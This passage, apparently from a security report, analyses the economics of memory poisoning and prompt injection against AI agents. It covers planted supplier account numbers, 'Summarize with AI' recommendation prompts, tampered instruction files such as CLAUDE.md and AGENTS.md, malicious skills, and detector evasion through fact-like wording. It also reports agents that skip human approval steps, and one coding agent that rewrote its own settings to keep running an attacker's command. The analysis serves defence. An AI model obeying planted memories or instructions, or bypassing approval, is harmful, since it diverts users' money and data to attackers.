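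A cap of $25,000 on each payment would have stopped none of the payments, because every invoice was for $20,000. A cap on the total can also fail if the attacker plants several account numbers and the agent treats each as a separate new account. Mao and colleagues write that a loose spending limit allows large unauthorised payments, while a tight one interferes with legitimate work.

The call-back check works only if the employee gets the phone number from a record that the agent can't change. If the agent supplies the number from memory, the attacker can plant a false number along with the false account and answer the call. The payment system also has to hold the money until someone has made the call. Patlan and colleagues' results suggest that instructing the agent to wait for confirmation would be much less reliable.

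The persistence in this example isn't unique to agents. If an employee enters false bank details in the company's supplier file, later payments also go to the thief. An agent that always takes account numbers from that file, and can't edit it, would pay the right account even with a false number in its memory. The memory attack is most dangerous if the agent uses its own notes instead of the file or can update the file.

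### Losses from business email fraud

Criminals already steal large sums by getting employees to pay the wrong account. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of business email compromise. Reported losses were almost $3.05 billion, according to CyberScoop, and most of the money went by wire transfer.

Nacha, which governs the American ACH network for bank payments, reports 21,442 complaints for 2024 in *FBI’s IC3 Finds Almost $8.5 Billion Lost to Business Email Compromise* (2025). Complaints rose by about 16% from that total, but losses rose by only about 10%, so the average loss per complaint fell slightly.

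The average loss in 2025 was about $123,000, which makes the $80,000 loss in the invented example look realistic. But a few very large thefts may account for much of that average, so a typical victim may lose less. The totals also don't show how often an AI agent rather than an employee made the payment, or whether anyone had poisoned the agent's memory.

Front-running earns far less per victim than this kind of email fraud. At Wang and Saxena's estimate of $10 per agent, earning $123,000 would take about 12,300 agents, which together would place nearly $200 million in orders. An email fraudster needs only one company to accept one false account number, though accomplices and frozen transfers reduce the proceeds.

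Business email fraudsters may also need little new skill to attack an agent that pays suppliers. Allodi and colleagues found that mass attackers are slow to replace methods that still work, but these fraudsters may not have to replace theirs, because a false notice of new bank details can be the same email whether an employee or an agent reads it. A fraudster could therefore poison an agent's memory without knowing that the company uses an agent.

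## What attackers have been seen to do

So far, the argument that attackers target valuable agents has rested on laboratory success rates and invented sums of money. Attackers' actual behavior is a better guide to what they find worthwhile. The available evidence ranges from laboratory tests to confirmed losses, and each kind covers a different part of the attacker's calculation.

| Evidence | What it can show about incentives | What it leaves open |
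|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | How often an attack works under fixed conditions | Whether anyone would bother to carry it out |
| Demonstration on a commercial product | What access and work an attacker needs | How often the attack works, and what it earns |
| Attempt against real users | That somebody expected to gain from it | Whether they did |
| Confirmed loss | What the victim lost, and sometimes what the attacker kept | How many other attempts failed |

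Laboratory tests leave little doubt that memory poisoning can work. *MemSecBench* (2026) covers 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. Malicious entries persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases, and the whole attack, from storage to action, succeeded in 50.3%. According to *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), a poisoned memory can still make an agent leak private data after a long series of harmless interactions. These results may not reflect what real attackers do, because researchers choose their own targets and don't need to make a profit.

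Demonstrations on commercial products are also weak evidence of which agents a criminal would choose, because researchers often pick well-known products to attract attention to their results. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days in July 2026, one of them through poisoned memory. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes using a bank transfer of €0.02 to turn the bank's assistant into a channel for phishing, without poisoning its memory.

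### Businesses that plant their own recommendations

The best evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory concerns advertising. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to get AI assistants to remember and favour them. Over 60 days, its security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 different prompts written to do this. The prompts came from 31 companies, including one that sold security products, across 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services.

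The method uses web links that contain a prompt. Most major assistants support such links, and when someone opens one, the prompt appears in the assistant's input box. A company puts the link behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website or sends it by email. The prompt contains a request for the summary the user expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. The most aggressive prompts contained whole passages of marketing copy.

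The request arrives in the user's own message, so an assistant that ignores instructions in web pages could still follow it. When attackers instead hide text in a document, they rely on the agent mistaking that text for an instruction. The first method requires the user to click.

A business doesn't need any technical skill to try this. A free software package called CiteMET supplies the code for the buttons, and website plugins do the same job. Their promoters market the idea as a language-model version of search engine optimisation, the practice of adjusting a website so that it ranks higher in search results.

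Microsoft's figures count attempts and don't measure how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the request, or whether any company gained a customer. Success varied between assistants and changed over time, and in several cases the researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The report's most alarming example is a hypothetical case in which a finance chief clicks a button and weeks later commits millions to a cloud supplier.

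The true number of attempts is probably higher, since a search of email traffic misses buttons that nobody emailed. All the prompts that Microsoft found contained an easily searchable command such as "remember", so the search may also miss prompts that state a plausible false fact without such a command.

Every case involved a real business, not hackers or scammers, although one prompt promoted a web address easily confused with that of a well-known site. An advertiser has to name itself in the prompt to benefit, so it can't stay anonymous. The companies evidently didn't expect much punishment. A thief who planted a false bank account would have far more to fear and would presumably disguise the prompt better.

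Like other mass attacks, this one can be profitable even if most attempts fail, because a failed attempt costs the company nothing. Suppose a company spends $200 on the buttons and 10,000 visitors click one. If 5% of their assistants store the request, and one in 100 of those users later buys something because of it, the company makes five extra sales. At a profit of $100 per sale, it earns $500, or $300 after paying for the buttons.

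A business could plausibly benefit from being recommended by an AI assistant. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026), based on data from Scrunch AI, a company that measures how assistants affect shopping, estimates that a recommendation influences consumers two to three times as much as a passing mention. That is a reason to seek recommendations, but not necessarily to use an assistant's memory to get them.

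Attackers can instead put misleading content on a web page that assistants are likely to retrieve. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (2026) tested this with fake brands. When models named a fake brand, they ranked it first in their recommendations 57% of the time and in the top three 84% of the time. A polluted page can influence everyone whose assistant retrieves it, whereas a planted memory affects only people who clicked. Giving the model orders can backfire. *The Injection Paradox* (2026) found that some safety-trained models became less likely to recommend a brand when they detected an injection promoting it in retrieved text.

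Microsoft's investigation therefore supports only part of the argument about high-value agents. It shows that people will try to poison memories for commercial gain when it costs almost nothing and carries little risk. But the companies didn't choose assistants by how much authority they had. The same button works on a student's chatbot and a finance director's assistant, and the company usually can't tell which one it has reached. Some of the businesses sold financial or medical services, where each customer may be worth a lot, but that value doesn't depend on the authority of the customer's assistant.

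### TrapDoor and the instruction files

Attackers with clearly criminal aims have so far mainly sought credentials. In May 2026, the security company Socket reported a campaign called TrapDoor, which tried to get developers to install malicious software packages. The Hacker News (2026) counts more than 34 packages in over 384 versions across three public code libraries, with the earliest activity on 22 May. According to Socket, the packages target cryptocurrency and AI developers and steal passwords, digital wallets, cloud credentials and browser data. Several also check whether stolen Amazon and GitHub credentials still work, so the attackers evidently wanted access they could use or sell immediately.

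TrapDoor seems to have targeted coding agents as well. SOCRadar, another security company, advises possible victims to look for unexpected changes to CLAUDE.md and .cursorrules, files that hold standing instructions for the coding agents Claude Code and Cursor. The campaign apparently targeted these files, not the notes that agents write for themselves.

Whether TrapDoor counts as memory poisoning depends on the definition. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) calls it "memory file poisoning" when an add-on writes hostile content into such files, because the agent can't tell who wrote an entry. Under a narrower definition, the agent itself has to store the hostile content, so TrapDoor was a break-in that changed the agent's instructions, much like Cisco's MemoryTrap demonstration.

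The effect can be similar, because a changed instruction file may still steer the agent after the developer deletes the package that changed it. But as with MemoryTrap, the hostile code was already running on the developer's computer and could take the credentials directly, so changing the agent's instructions was presumably an extra way to steal more or keep access for longer. SOCRadar notes that public reporting includes no definitive list of victims or figure for their losses.

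In a case from October 2026, the hostile file seems to have relied on the agent to do the damage. Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* describes an instruction file, AGENTS.md, that the company found on a customer's machine. A website can save such a file to the Downloads folder without the user's approval, and a coding agent later opened in that folder may follow it. This file contained instructions for OpenAI's coding agent Codex to install a malicious package, but Forever Security's software stopped the attack. Nobody knew how the file had got onto the machine, according to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026).

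When Forever Security tested the method, Codex ran the attacker's code in more than 90% of attempts. It first changed its own settings for the whole computer, so that every later session also ran the attacker's command. The attack persists through these settings, which are more reliable than a memory that the agent has to retrieve and act on. Forever Security sells protection against such attacks, and its figure applies only if the user has already worked in the Downloads folder, because otherwise Codex doesn't treat the folder as trusted.

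### Malicious skills and hidden web text

Criminals have also published malicious skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent a new task. Underhill (2026), in *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub*, reports that the security company Koi found 341 of them in the public library for OpenClaw, 335 apparently from one campaign. According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), such skills posed as useful tools, such as automated cryptocurrency traders, and their instructions tricked people into installing software that steals passwords.

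*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious agent skills from public sources and concluded that most were ordinary supply-chain abuse, in which attackers hide malicious code in software that people choose to install. At least one skill contained a script that rewrote the agent's own prompt.

*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 OpenClaw skills, identifies 49 as likely malicious and names five. One poisons the agent's memory with the attacker's content. The other four collect card details, login credentials or digital wallet keys, or manipulate online votes. The memory skill suggests that someone other than an advertiser has offered a memory attack to the public, but its presence in a library doesn't show that it harmed anyone or made money.

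Profit is a less common motive for hidden instructions on websites than for the skills. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources and confirmed about 15,400 instances. Roughly a tenth were meant to improve somebody's reputation, and many more were meant to protect a site's content or identify visiting bots. The most common template told the model to return random numbers. In tests, models followed the instructions at most 8% of the time, and about 1% or less when they received the page with its structure intact. The tests didn't measure whether anything was saved to memory.

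Google ran a similar search. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's researchers as finding mostly experiments and pranks, although the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google cautions that the scan left out most social media.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments. These attackers were relying on the agent's authority to make payments, since the text can't work without it. The attack doesn't require a memory entry if the agent pays immediately.

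### No confirmed losses

No news report published by early November 2026 appears to describe a confirmed loss from memory poisoning at a company, financial firm or hospital. For hospitals, the lack of reports is weaker evidence that no loss has occurred, because staff might record a wrong dose as an ordinary clinical error without examining an agent's memory.

Incident databases can make attacks look more harmful than the evidence shows. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI incident monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* attributes the prompts to "over 50 companies", although Microsoft counted 31, and describes the harm as having already happened. OECD's *TrapDoor Malware Exploits AI Coding Assistants to Steal Crypto and Credentials* (2026) describes significant harm from hijacked assistants,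 but the malware could steal credentials without them and nobody has published a total for the losses. Counting both entries as successful memory attacks would greatly overstate the evidence.

Reports of AI-related crime against banks can also mislead when the AI agents are the attackers' tools rather than their targets. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* describes a campaign against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. The attackers allegedly used AI agents to collect passwords and customer data and to get into bank accounts. The article describes no role for the banks' own agents or their memories. The claims come from the security company Straiker, and nobody has independently verified them for all the alleged targets.

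### Will attackers adopt it?

Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports the expectation that attackers will move into agent memory. Criminals already value agents for what they are allowed to do. Unit 42 points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions, so the attacker doesn't need to break into each system separately. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals are developing tools to inject instructions into agents. Once such a tool works, the attacker needs to add only one sentence to ask the agent to remember something.

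The advertisers in Microsoft's investigation also showed how quickly a memory attack can spread when the code is free. A fraudster could use the same kind of link to plant a false supplier in an agent's memory instead of a favourable opinion, and this takes so little extra effort that even work-averse attackers might adopt it. Memory would become a more attractive target as companies let agents pay bills without approval, especially where the same payment recurs every month and a stolen password would soon stop working.

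Sceptics can answer that attackers have had good opportunities to poison memories and have mostly stolen credentials instead. The people behind the OpenClaw skills could have written instructions for the agent to store, but many instead tricked its owner into installing a password stealer. Attackers can use a working password immediately, but they gain nothing from a planted memory until the right task comes up. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. Even this simple method can reach many people, since one family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

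Better AI won't necessarily make attackers prefer to target memory, because it makes older methods easier too. In the alleged campaign against banks, the attackers reportedly switched to ready-made attack code when the models refused a request. As long as phishing, stolen logins and known software flaws remain profitable, criminals have reason to switch to memory attacks only if they expect to gain something extra.

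So far, the sceptics have described criminals' behaviour more accurately. Attackers do target agents that have authority and access to money, but they usually steal the credentials and leave, or use the agent for a single action. Memory poisoning would give them an added advantage if an agent could make payments that a stolen login could not, or if companies cancelled stolen credentials much faster. A fraud case in which investigators traced several diverted payments to one planted memory entry would be strong evidence against the sceptics' view.

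David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, also thinks attackers aren't yet using the technique broadly. He told IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* in November 2026 that most demonstrations still come from security researchers, which gives companies time to prepare. He was presumably talking about criminals, since 31 businesses had already tried it for advertising. His view is somewhat more credible because security companies more often have a reason to exaggerate a threat than to play it down. He expects attackers to use poisoned memory later as "a quiet form of persistence", because no malicious program has to keep running.

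Because these attacks are quiet, the lack of reported cases is also harder to interpret. Even ordinary malware can stay hidden for a long time. According to Forever Security, the campaign behind the package in the Downloads folder case went unnoticed for about two years. If an agent paid a thief because its memory held a false bank account, the victim might report the loss as business email fraud and never check the agent's memory.

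How many attacks could have gone unnoticed depends on how often someone would trace and report one. If each successful attack independently has a chance r of being traced and reported, the probability of no public case after N attacks is (1 − r)ᴺ. With r at 5%, that probability is 36% after 20 attacks but only 0.6% after 100. With r at 1%, it is still 37% after 100. The lack of public cases is therefore compatible with dozens of hidden attacks, or with hundreds if companies almost never inspect their agents' memories. Thousands of attacks would probably have produced a public case unless nearly every victim had failed to look.

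Delay alone can't explain the lack of reported attacks either. An entry planted in October 2026 might not have taken effect by November, but most entries planted in the spring with a delay of a few weeks would have. Kasabji is probably right that criminals aren't yet using the technique on a large scale. The evidence against its use by a few patient attackers is much weaker, particularly for spies, who don't take money and so leave no missing payment to investigate.

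## How defences change the attacker's calculation

A company can deter a thief without stopping every attack if the thief's expected gain falls below the cost of attacking. The expected gain from planting one entry is g × (p₁ + n × p₂), where g is the gain from each successful action, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the first session and in each later one, and n is the number of later sessions before someone removes the entry. A defence can lower any of these four values.

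The table starts from the earlier Mem0 example, with $1,000 per success and 50 later sessions. The size of each improvement is invented.

| Defence | What changes | Expected gain per planting |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | $1,419 |
| Narrow write rules and source separation | Both success rates halve | $710 |
| Spending limit or human approval | Gain per success falls to $200 | $284 |
| Provenance, expiry and review | 5 later sessions instead of 50 | $258 |
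| All of these | All three quantities | $26 |

Halving the success rates doesn't deter an attack that costs $500, but either of the other improvements does. The effects multiply, so three moderate defences together leave the attacker almost nothing. The table leaves out separate memories for each user because their effect depends on how many people would otherwise share a memory. It also applies only to thieves, since a spending limit does nothing against a saboteur who wants to corrupt patient records.

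### Controlling what the agent stores

A narrow write rule lists what an agent may remember. A travel-booking agent might be allowed to save a user's seat preference but nothing about payments. Dash and colleagues call such rules the simplest first line of defence, and note that OpenClaw, which saves less, stored about half as many planted entries as HERMES. The rule fails if the agent's job requires it to remember the kind of information the attacker wants to falsify. An agent that pays suppliers, for example, has to remember their bank details unless it reads them from a file it can't edit.

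Source separation keeps outside content apart from the user's own words when the agent decides what to save. An attacker then can't trigger a save by disguising a sentence on a web page as the user's preference. Dash and colleagues want the same separation when an agent summarizes a long session. But the separation doesn't help if the hostile text arrives in the user's own message, as it did with the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found.

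Many companies already have software that looks for prompt injection, and they might expect it to protect memory too. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench. In the table, "explicit" attacks are the strong-signal ones described earlier, and "fact-like" attacks are the weak-signal ones.

| Detector | All attacks caught | False alarms | Explicit attacks caught | Fact-like attacks caught |
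|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |

PromptArmor did best, probably because it uses a large language model as the guard. Adapting it to memory poisoning made it slightly worse, and it caught 61.60% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.67%. Retraining raised PIGuard's detection of fact-like attacks to 47%, but it also raised the false-alarm rate to 5.33%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because a fact-like attack contains nothing unusual for a detector to find.

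Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a burden. If an agent makes 10,000 harmless writes and PromptArmor checks the input behind each one, it will raise about 100 false alarms. If there are also ten attacks, it will catch about seven, so only about one alarm in 15 will be real. Reviewing every alarm at five minutes each would take about nine hours. A company that deletes the flagged entries without review saves that time but loses about 100 useful memories.

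The 1% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. The published percentages are consistent with a sample of 300 harmless inputs, which would mean the rate is based on three false alarms. The true rate could then plausibly be between 0.2% and 3%, or 20 to 300 false alarms per 10,000 writes. The rate may also change when a company switches language models. Deshmukh and Das say in *MemShield* that no existing defence guarantees a limit on false alarms that still holds after such a switch.

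An attacker can respond to a detector by changing the type of attack. On HERMES, a conditional command worked from start to finish in about 70% of cases and a plausible false fact in 27%. If PromptArmor stopped each type at its average rate for that type, the conditional command would succeed 11% of the time and the false fact 16%. The false fact would then be the better choice, and the attacker's best success rate would fall from about 70% to 16%, a smaller reduction than the detector's record on explicit attacks suggests.

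Attackers may be able to evade detection just by wording their attacks more politely. *When Agents Remember Too Much* tested PromptArmor with a ChatGPT model as the guard. PromptArmor caught 85% of attacks phrased as orders but only 6% of the same attacks phrased as descriptions or requests. DataFilter caught no attacks of either kind.

### Scoring entries before and after storage

The same study measured how well AM-Sentry, a defence designed for memory, protects agents and how much it reduces their usefulness. The attacker sends an email or calendar invitation containing a false statement, such as a colleague's new address. The researchers tried 16 attacks, five times each, on five agents with four language models. Without a defence, the agents stored about 98% of the planted entries and acted on about 60%.

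AM-Sentry has a write policy with three levels of strictness. The loosest asks a language model whether the information will be useful. The middle one has the model give four scores between 0 and 1, then combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × utility + 0.4 × trust

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The agent stores the entry only if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact details and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1 for something the user said and 0.2 for an email from an untrusted sender.

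This formula gives an instruction from an untrusted sender a vulnerability of 0.8, so the agent rejects it. A changed address from the same sender has a vulnerability of 0.08. If the model rates the address as essential, the address has a usefulness of at least 0.6 even with a trust score of zero, and the agent stores it. A false bank account described as a fact would have a vulnerability of zero, whoever sent it. This may explain why the middle policy still admitted at least 70% of politely worded attacks with ChatGPT and Gemini.

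The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and rejects anything that looks likely to redirect messages, leak information or enable unauthorised actions. A second model then looks for signs that the text has manipulated the first. Under this policy, agents running on three of the four models stored an average of 15% of the attacks. Agents running on the fourth, Llama 3.1 8B, stored 77%, because this small model had trouble applying the detailed checklist.

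AM-Sentry can also screen memories when the agent retrieves them, removing entries that are irrelevant to the user's request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. With both the strictest policy and the screen, the whole attack succeeded less than 12% of the time on three of the models and 20% of the time on Llama.

The defences reduced usefulness only slightly. The researchers gave each agent a simulated work week, then asked it questions and set it tasks. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by its similarity to a reference answer. On A-MEM, the strictest policy or the screen lowered this score by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models and hardly at all with DeepSeek. Llama lost some usefulness even under the loosest policy because it blocked many legitimate memories. The test covered only five days of simulated email, so it is limited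 evidence of what an agent would forget over a year.

Cutting the attack's success rate from about 60% to 12% with AM-Sentry would deter some thieves but not others. Suppose each attempt costs $500 and the agent reads the email every time. Without a defence, the attack pays if a success earns more than $833. With AM-Sentry, a success has to earn more than $4,167. That would deter a thief who stood to gain $2,000, but not one who could divert $60,000. Deterring the second thief would require a success rate below 0.83%.

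The attackers in these tests also didn't know about the defence. The researchers chose the weights in the formulas by intuition, and an attacker who knew the weights could presumably write an email that scored well.

### Comparing memories with one another

*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares the memories an agent retrieves. It works out separately what each memory would lead the agent to do, then discards any whose reasoning differs too much from the rest. For example, if one memory would lead the agent to reply to a phishing email and three others wouldn't, the system discards the first.

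The system also stores the rejected reasoning as a "lesson". Before acting, the agent compares its plan with these lessons and reconsiders if it finds a match, which is meant to keep it from copying earlier mistakes. In one test, removing the lessons raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 41% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions from 64% to 38%. The lessons therefore seem to do more to keep the agent accurate than to stop attacks.

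Wei and colleagues report that A-MemGuard cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure matches the retrieval step in their health-record tests, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Success for the whole attack fell less, from 100% to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and retrieval method. On a general question-answering agent, it fell by only 5 to 19 percentage points, and in one set-up it stayed at 43%.

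These tests used AgentPoison, which requires access to the memory store. A-MemGuard reduced the success rate of an attack that plants entries through ordinary questions from about 67% to 26% with GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% with Llama 3.1 8B. Both are small, older models. The defence's effect on accuracy for ordinary health-record questions ranged from a gain of 1.3 percentage points to a loss of 11.7, which could be unacceptable in a hospital.

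Retrieving more memories made the comparison more reliable. The attack succeeded 42% of the time when the agent retrieved two memories and 4% when it retrieved eight. But in the undefended health-record agent that Sunil and colleagues studied, retrieving more memories helped the attacker. Retrieving more memories therefore helps the owner only if the system compares them before using them, and each comparison takes extra computation.

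The method relies on most of the retrieved memories being genuine. According to *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026), an attacker can defeat it by planting enough consistent false entries to form the majority. This takes more effort and may attract attention. Deshmukh and Das found that coordinated attacks leave patterns in metadata, the information about each entry other than its content, and built MemShield to look for them.

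A single false fact may be a more serious problem. If the agent's memory has only one entry about a supplier's bank account, A-MemGuard has nothing to compare it with. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark that tested an adapted version of this defence, had to skip the check whenever the agent retrieved only one record. The most profitable entry to plant may therefore be one of the hardest for A-MemGuard to catch.

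A related defence monitors the agent's actions instead of its stored entries. *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent with a separate memory that records only what matters for security. A small model updates this shadow memory after each step, then approves or blocks the next action.

In one example, a user asks an agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. Each request is routine, but the shadow memory records that the document is confidential and the recipient works for a possible competitor, so the system blocks the email. This defence cut the success rate of such step-by-step attacks from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of harmless tasks. These percentages are consistent with a small test in which two of 24 attacks succeeded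 and the agent completed 17 of 18 harmless tasks.

The researchers explicitly exclude memory poisoning from the threats they cover. The shadow memory starts empty with each task, so it would contain no record of an email that planted a false account number three weeks earlier. A payment to that account might look like what the user wanted. The 8.3% result therefore can't be compared with A-MemGuard's results or AM-Sentry's 12%. Those two also come from different attacks and agents.

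Comparisons within each study are more informative than comparisons between studies. On the health-record agent, a language model that checked memories one at a time left the attack's success rate at 100% in three of four set-ups, while A-MemGuard cut it to 36% or less in all four. In the AM-Sentry tests, a system that screened new memories only for usefulness admitted an average of 84% of the attacks.

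Gao and colleagues compared several kinds of defence in the same tests and found that none covered every stage. Checks made when a memory is written mainly stopped the most visible attacks, and checks made at retrieval stopped some attacks that combine harmless-looking records. Models acting as judges reduced the overall harm but did not prevent all of it.

### Limiting what a false memory can do

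A spending limit stops the payment system from sending more than a set amount, even if nobody notices that the agent is relying on a false memory. In the earlier supplier example, a cap on total payments to a new account was enough to make a $500 attack unprofitable.

The payment system has to enforce the limit, because an attacker can raise a limit kept in the agent's memory by planting an entry like MemGhost's false Zelle limit. If the bank enforces the limit, the false entry can at most lead the agent to attempt a payment that the bank refuses.

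An organisation can defend against data theft by restricting the agent to a list of approved addresses and websites. An attacker gains nothing by planting an instruction to copy documents if the agent can't send them anywhere the attacker can read them. Such a list is practical for an agent that writes only to colleagues, but much less so for one that researches suppliers on the web.

Requiring human approval reduces the attacker's gain by limiting the attack to actions that don't need approval. But an approver may see only the agent's explanation, which can be based on the same false memory. Software outside the model also has to enforce the requirement, because agents in Patlan and colleagues' tests often skipped the approval step.

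Lin and colleagues describe PerMIT, a system that ties each confirmation to an exact value and a particular tool, so approval to pay one account number can't authorise a payment to another. This prevents an agent from reusing an old approval, but an approver who doesn't know the right account number can still accept a false one. An employee who handles 200 requests a day, nearly all of them genuine, may also get tired and stop reading them carefully.

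### Finding entries sooner and containing them

*MemLineage* (2026) tracks provenance by attaching a digitally signed trust label to every memory entry and recording which earlier entries the agent used to produce it. This matters most after the agent has summarized something, because a summary of a hostile email is in the agent's own words and may look no different from a summary of an honest one. If the summary carries the email's low trust label, the agent can still treat it with caution.

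The labels also help with cleanup. An investigator can trace a fraudulent payment to the email that caused it and find everything else the agent derived from that email. Lin and colleagues describe a similar system for skills, which links each part of a skill to the past sessions that support it. If someone deletes one of the records of those sessions, the system withdraws the skill until someone repairs it.

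A provenance label shows who supplied a statement but not whether it is true. If a thief has broken into a supplier's email account, a false notice about bank details will be labelled as coming from a trusted sender. Filtering by label may also exclude too much, because much of what an office agent needs to remember comes from outsiders, and an agent that ignored all of it would be safer but of little use.

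Expiry dates limit the number of later sessions that a planted entry can affect. An entry that disappears after 30 days can't redirect an invoice that arrives after 60. But if an agent copies a planted instruction into a new entry, as often happened in MemoryDojo, and the copy gets a new expiry date, the attack can outlast the original indefinitely. Copies therefore have to inherit the original's expiry date. Expiry also deletes correct information, such as the details of a supplier that the company pays once a year.

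Regular review can find planted entries that haven't expired, but it has to cover more than one session. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting an entry looks like a normal write and using it later looks like a normal read, so neither session contains evidence of both. Agents that run more often also need more frequent review.

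Companies may maintain their agents' memories for reasons other than security. *MemGuard* (2026) describes a system that scores an agent's past experiences, gives less weight to unreliable ones and retires outdated or contradictory ones. On coding and web tasks, it outperformed the best earlier memory system by 2.4 to 7.9 percentage points. Some memory checks can therefore make an agent more useful, which gives its owner a reason to pay for them even if an attack seems unlikely. The tests included no attacks, so they don't show whether the system removes planted entries.

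If each employee's memory is separate, a planted entry affects only the person whose session stored it. An attacker who wants to influence 20 employees then has to plant 20 entries, instead of one in a shared memory, though an email to all 20 might still do this with little effort. Separation fails when an agent copies entries from a private memory to a shared one. Lin and colleagues describe a system called MAPLE-Guard that checks entries again when they are copied this way. Separate memories also prevent employees from benefiting from methods the agent learned with someone else.

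### Do valuable agents have better protection?

High-value agents could be less attractive to attackers than ordinary ones if their owners spend more on defence. A bank has more reason than a student to pay for call-backs, separate memories and a review team. The AM-Sentry results suggest that spending more can help, since the strictest policy let 15% of attacks into memory with three commercially hosted models and 77% with a small model run locally.

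Extra protection makes a more valuable agent a less attractive target only if it outweighs the attacker's extra gain. Suppose attacks on an ordinary agent succeed 20% of the time and earn $500, for an average of $100 per attempt. If a successful attack on another agent earns $60,000, its owner must cut the success rate to about 0.17%, a 120-fold reduction, to bring the average down to $100. If an attempt costs the same in both cases, any higher success rate makes the second agent more attractive. No memory defence tested so far has been shown to achieve a reduction that large across a complete attack.

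A strict spending limit can achieve more because it directly reduces how much an attacker can steal. But companies give agents authority so that employees don't have to approve every payment, and a limit strict enough to deter every thief removes much of that benefit. Some agents may be valuable targets because their owners decided stricter limits would be too inconvenient.

High spending also doesn't guarantee good security. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) compares fraud at cash machines in several countries. When a customer in the United States disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there became careless and eventually suffered waves of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the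 money more effectively.

No survey appears to compare the defences of high-value and ordinary agents. Change Healthcare was missing a second login step, which gives some reason to doubt that owners always protect what is valuable.

### Who loses when an agent is insecure

Anderson's general rule is that problems are likely when the party able to protect a system isn't the one that suffers if it fails. One of his examples is medical payment systems, which insurers paid for and which failed to protect patients' privacy when privacy conflicted with the insurers' wish to collect information.

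An agent's vendor and the company or hospital that deploys it share control over its security. The vendor designs the memory and decides which protections are on by default, and the deployer decides what the agent may read and do. Patients and customers may suffer the worst harm, but they usually can't inspect the memory or choose a different agent.

Suppose a memory defence for a hospital's agent costs $100,000 a year and would prevent $300,000 in expected harm. Of this harm, $10,000 would fall on the vendor as lost business, $60,000 on the hospital and $230,000 on patients. The defence is worth having, but neither the vendor nor the hospital would save enough to pay for it alone. If the law made the hospital compensate patients for another $50,000 of their losses, the hospital would save $110,000 by buying the defence and so would have a reason to do it.

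Vendors have further reasons to put off security. Anderson argues that in markets where early success attracts more users, companies benefit from releasing a product quickly and fixing it later. Strict controls also make a product harder for developers to build on. An agent that saves memories freely and uses them across many tasks is easy to sell, but a customer may notice checks on what it saves only when it forgets something.

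Owners also have little reason to prevent harm to other organisations. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that people who would spend $100 on antivirus software to protect themselves wouldn't spend even $1 to stop their computers being used to attack Amazon. A small supplier might similarly see little point in protecting an agent that only writes its invoices. If an attacker plants a false account number in that agent's memory, the supplier's customers may pay the attacker instead. The supplier would also suffer, but perhaps only after several invoices had gone unpaid.

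Defences affect thieves and saboteurs differently. A company whose agent pays the wrong account loses its own money, so it has a fairly strong reason to add call-backs and payment limits. A hospital bears only part of the harm from a wrong prescription. Clinical agents may therefore be less well protected against the attacks that hurt patients most, although these attacks also earn thieves the least.

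### Advice and law

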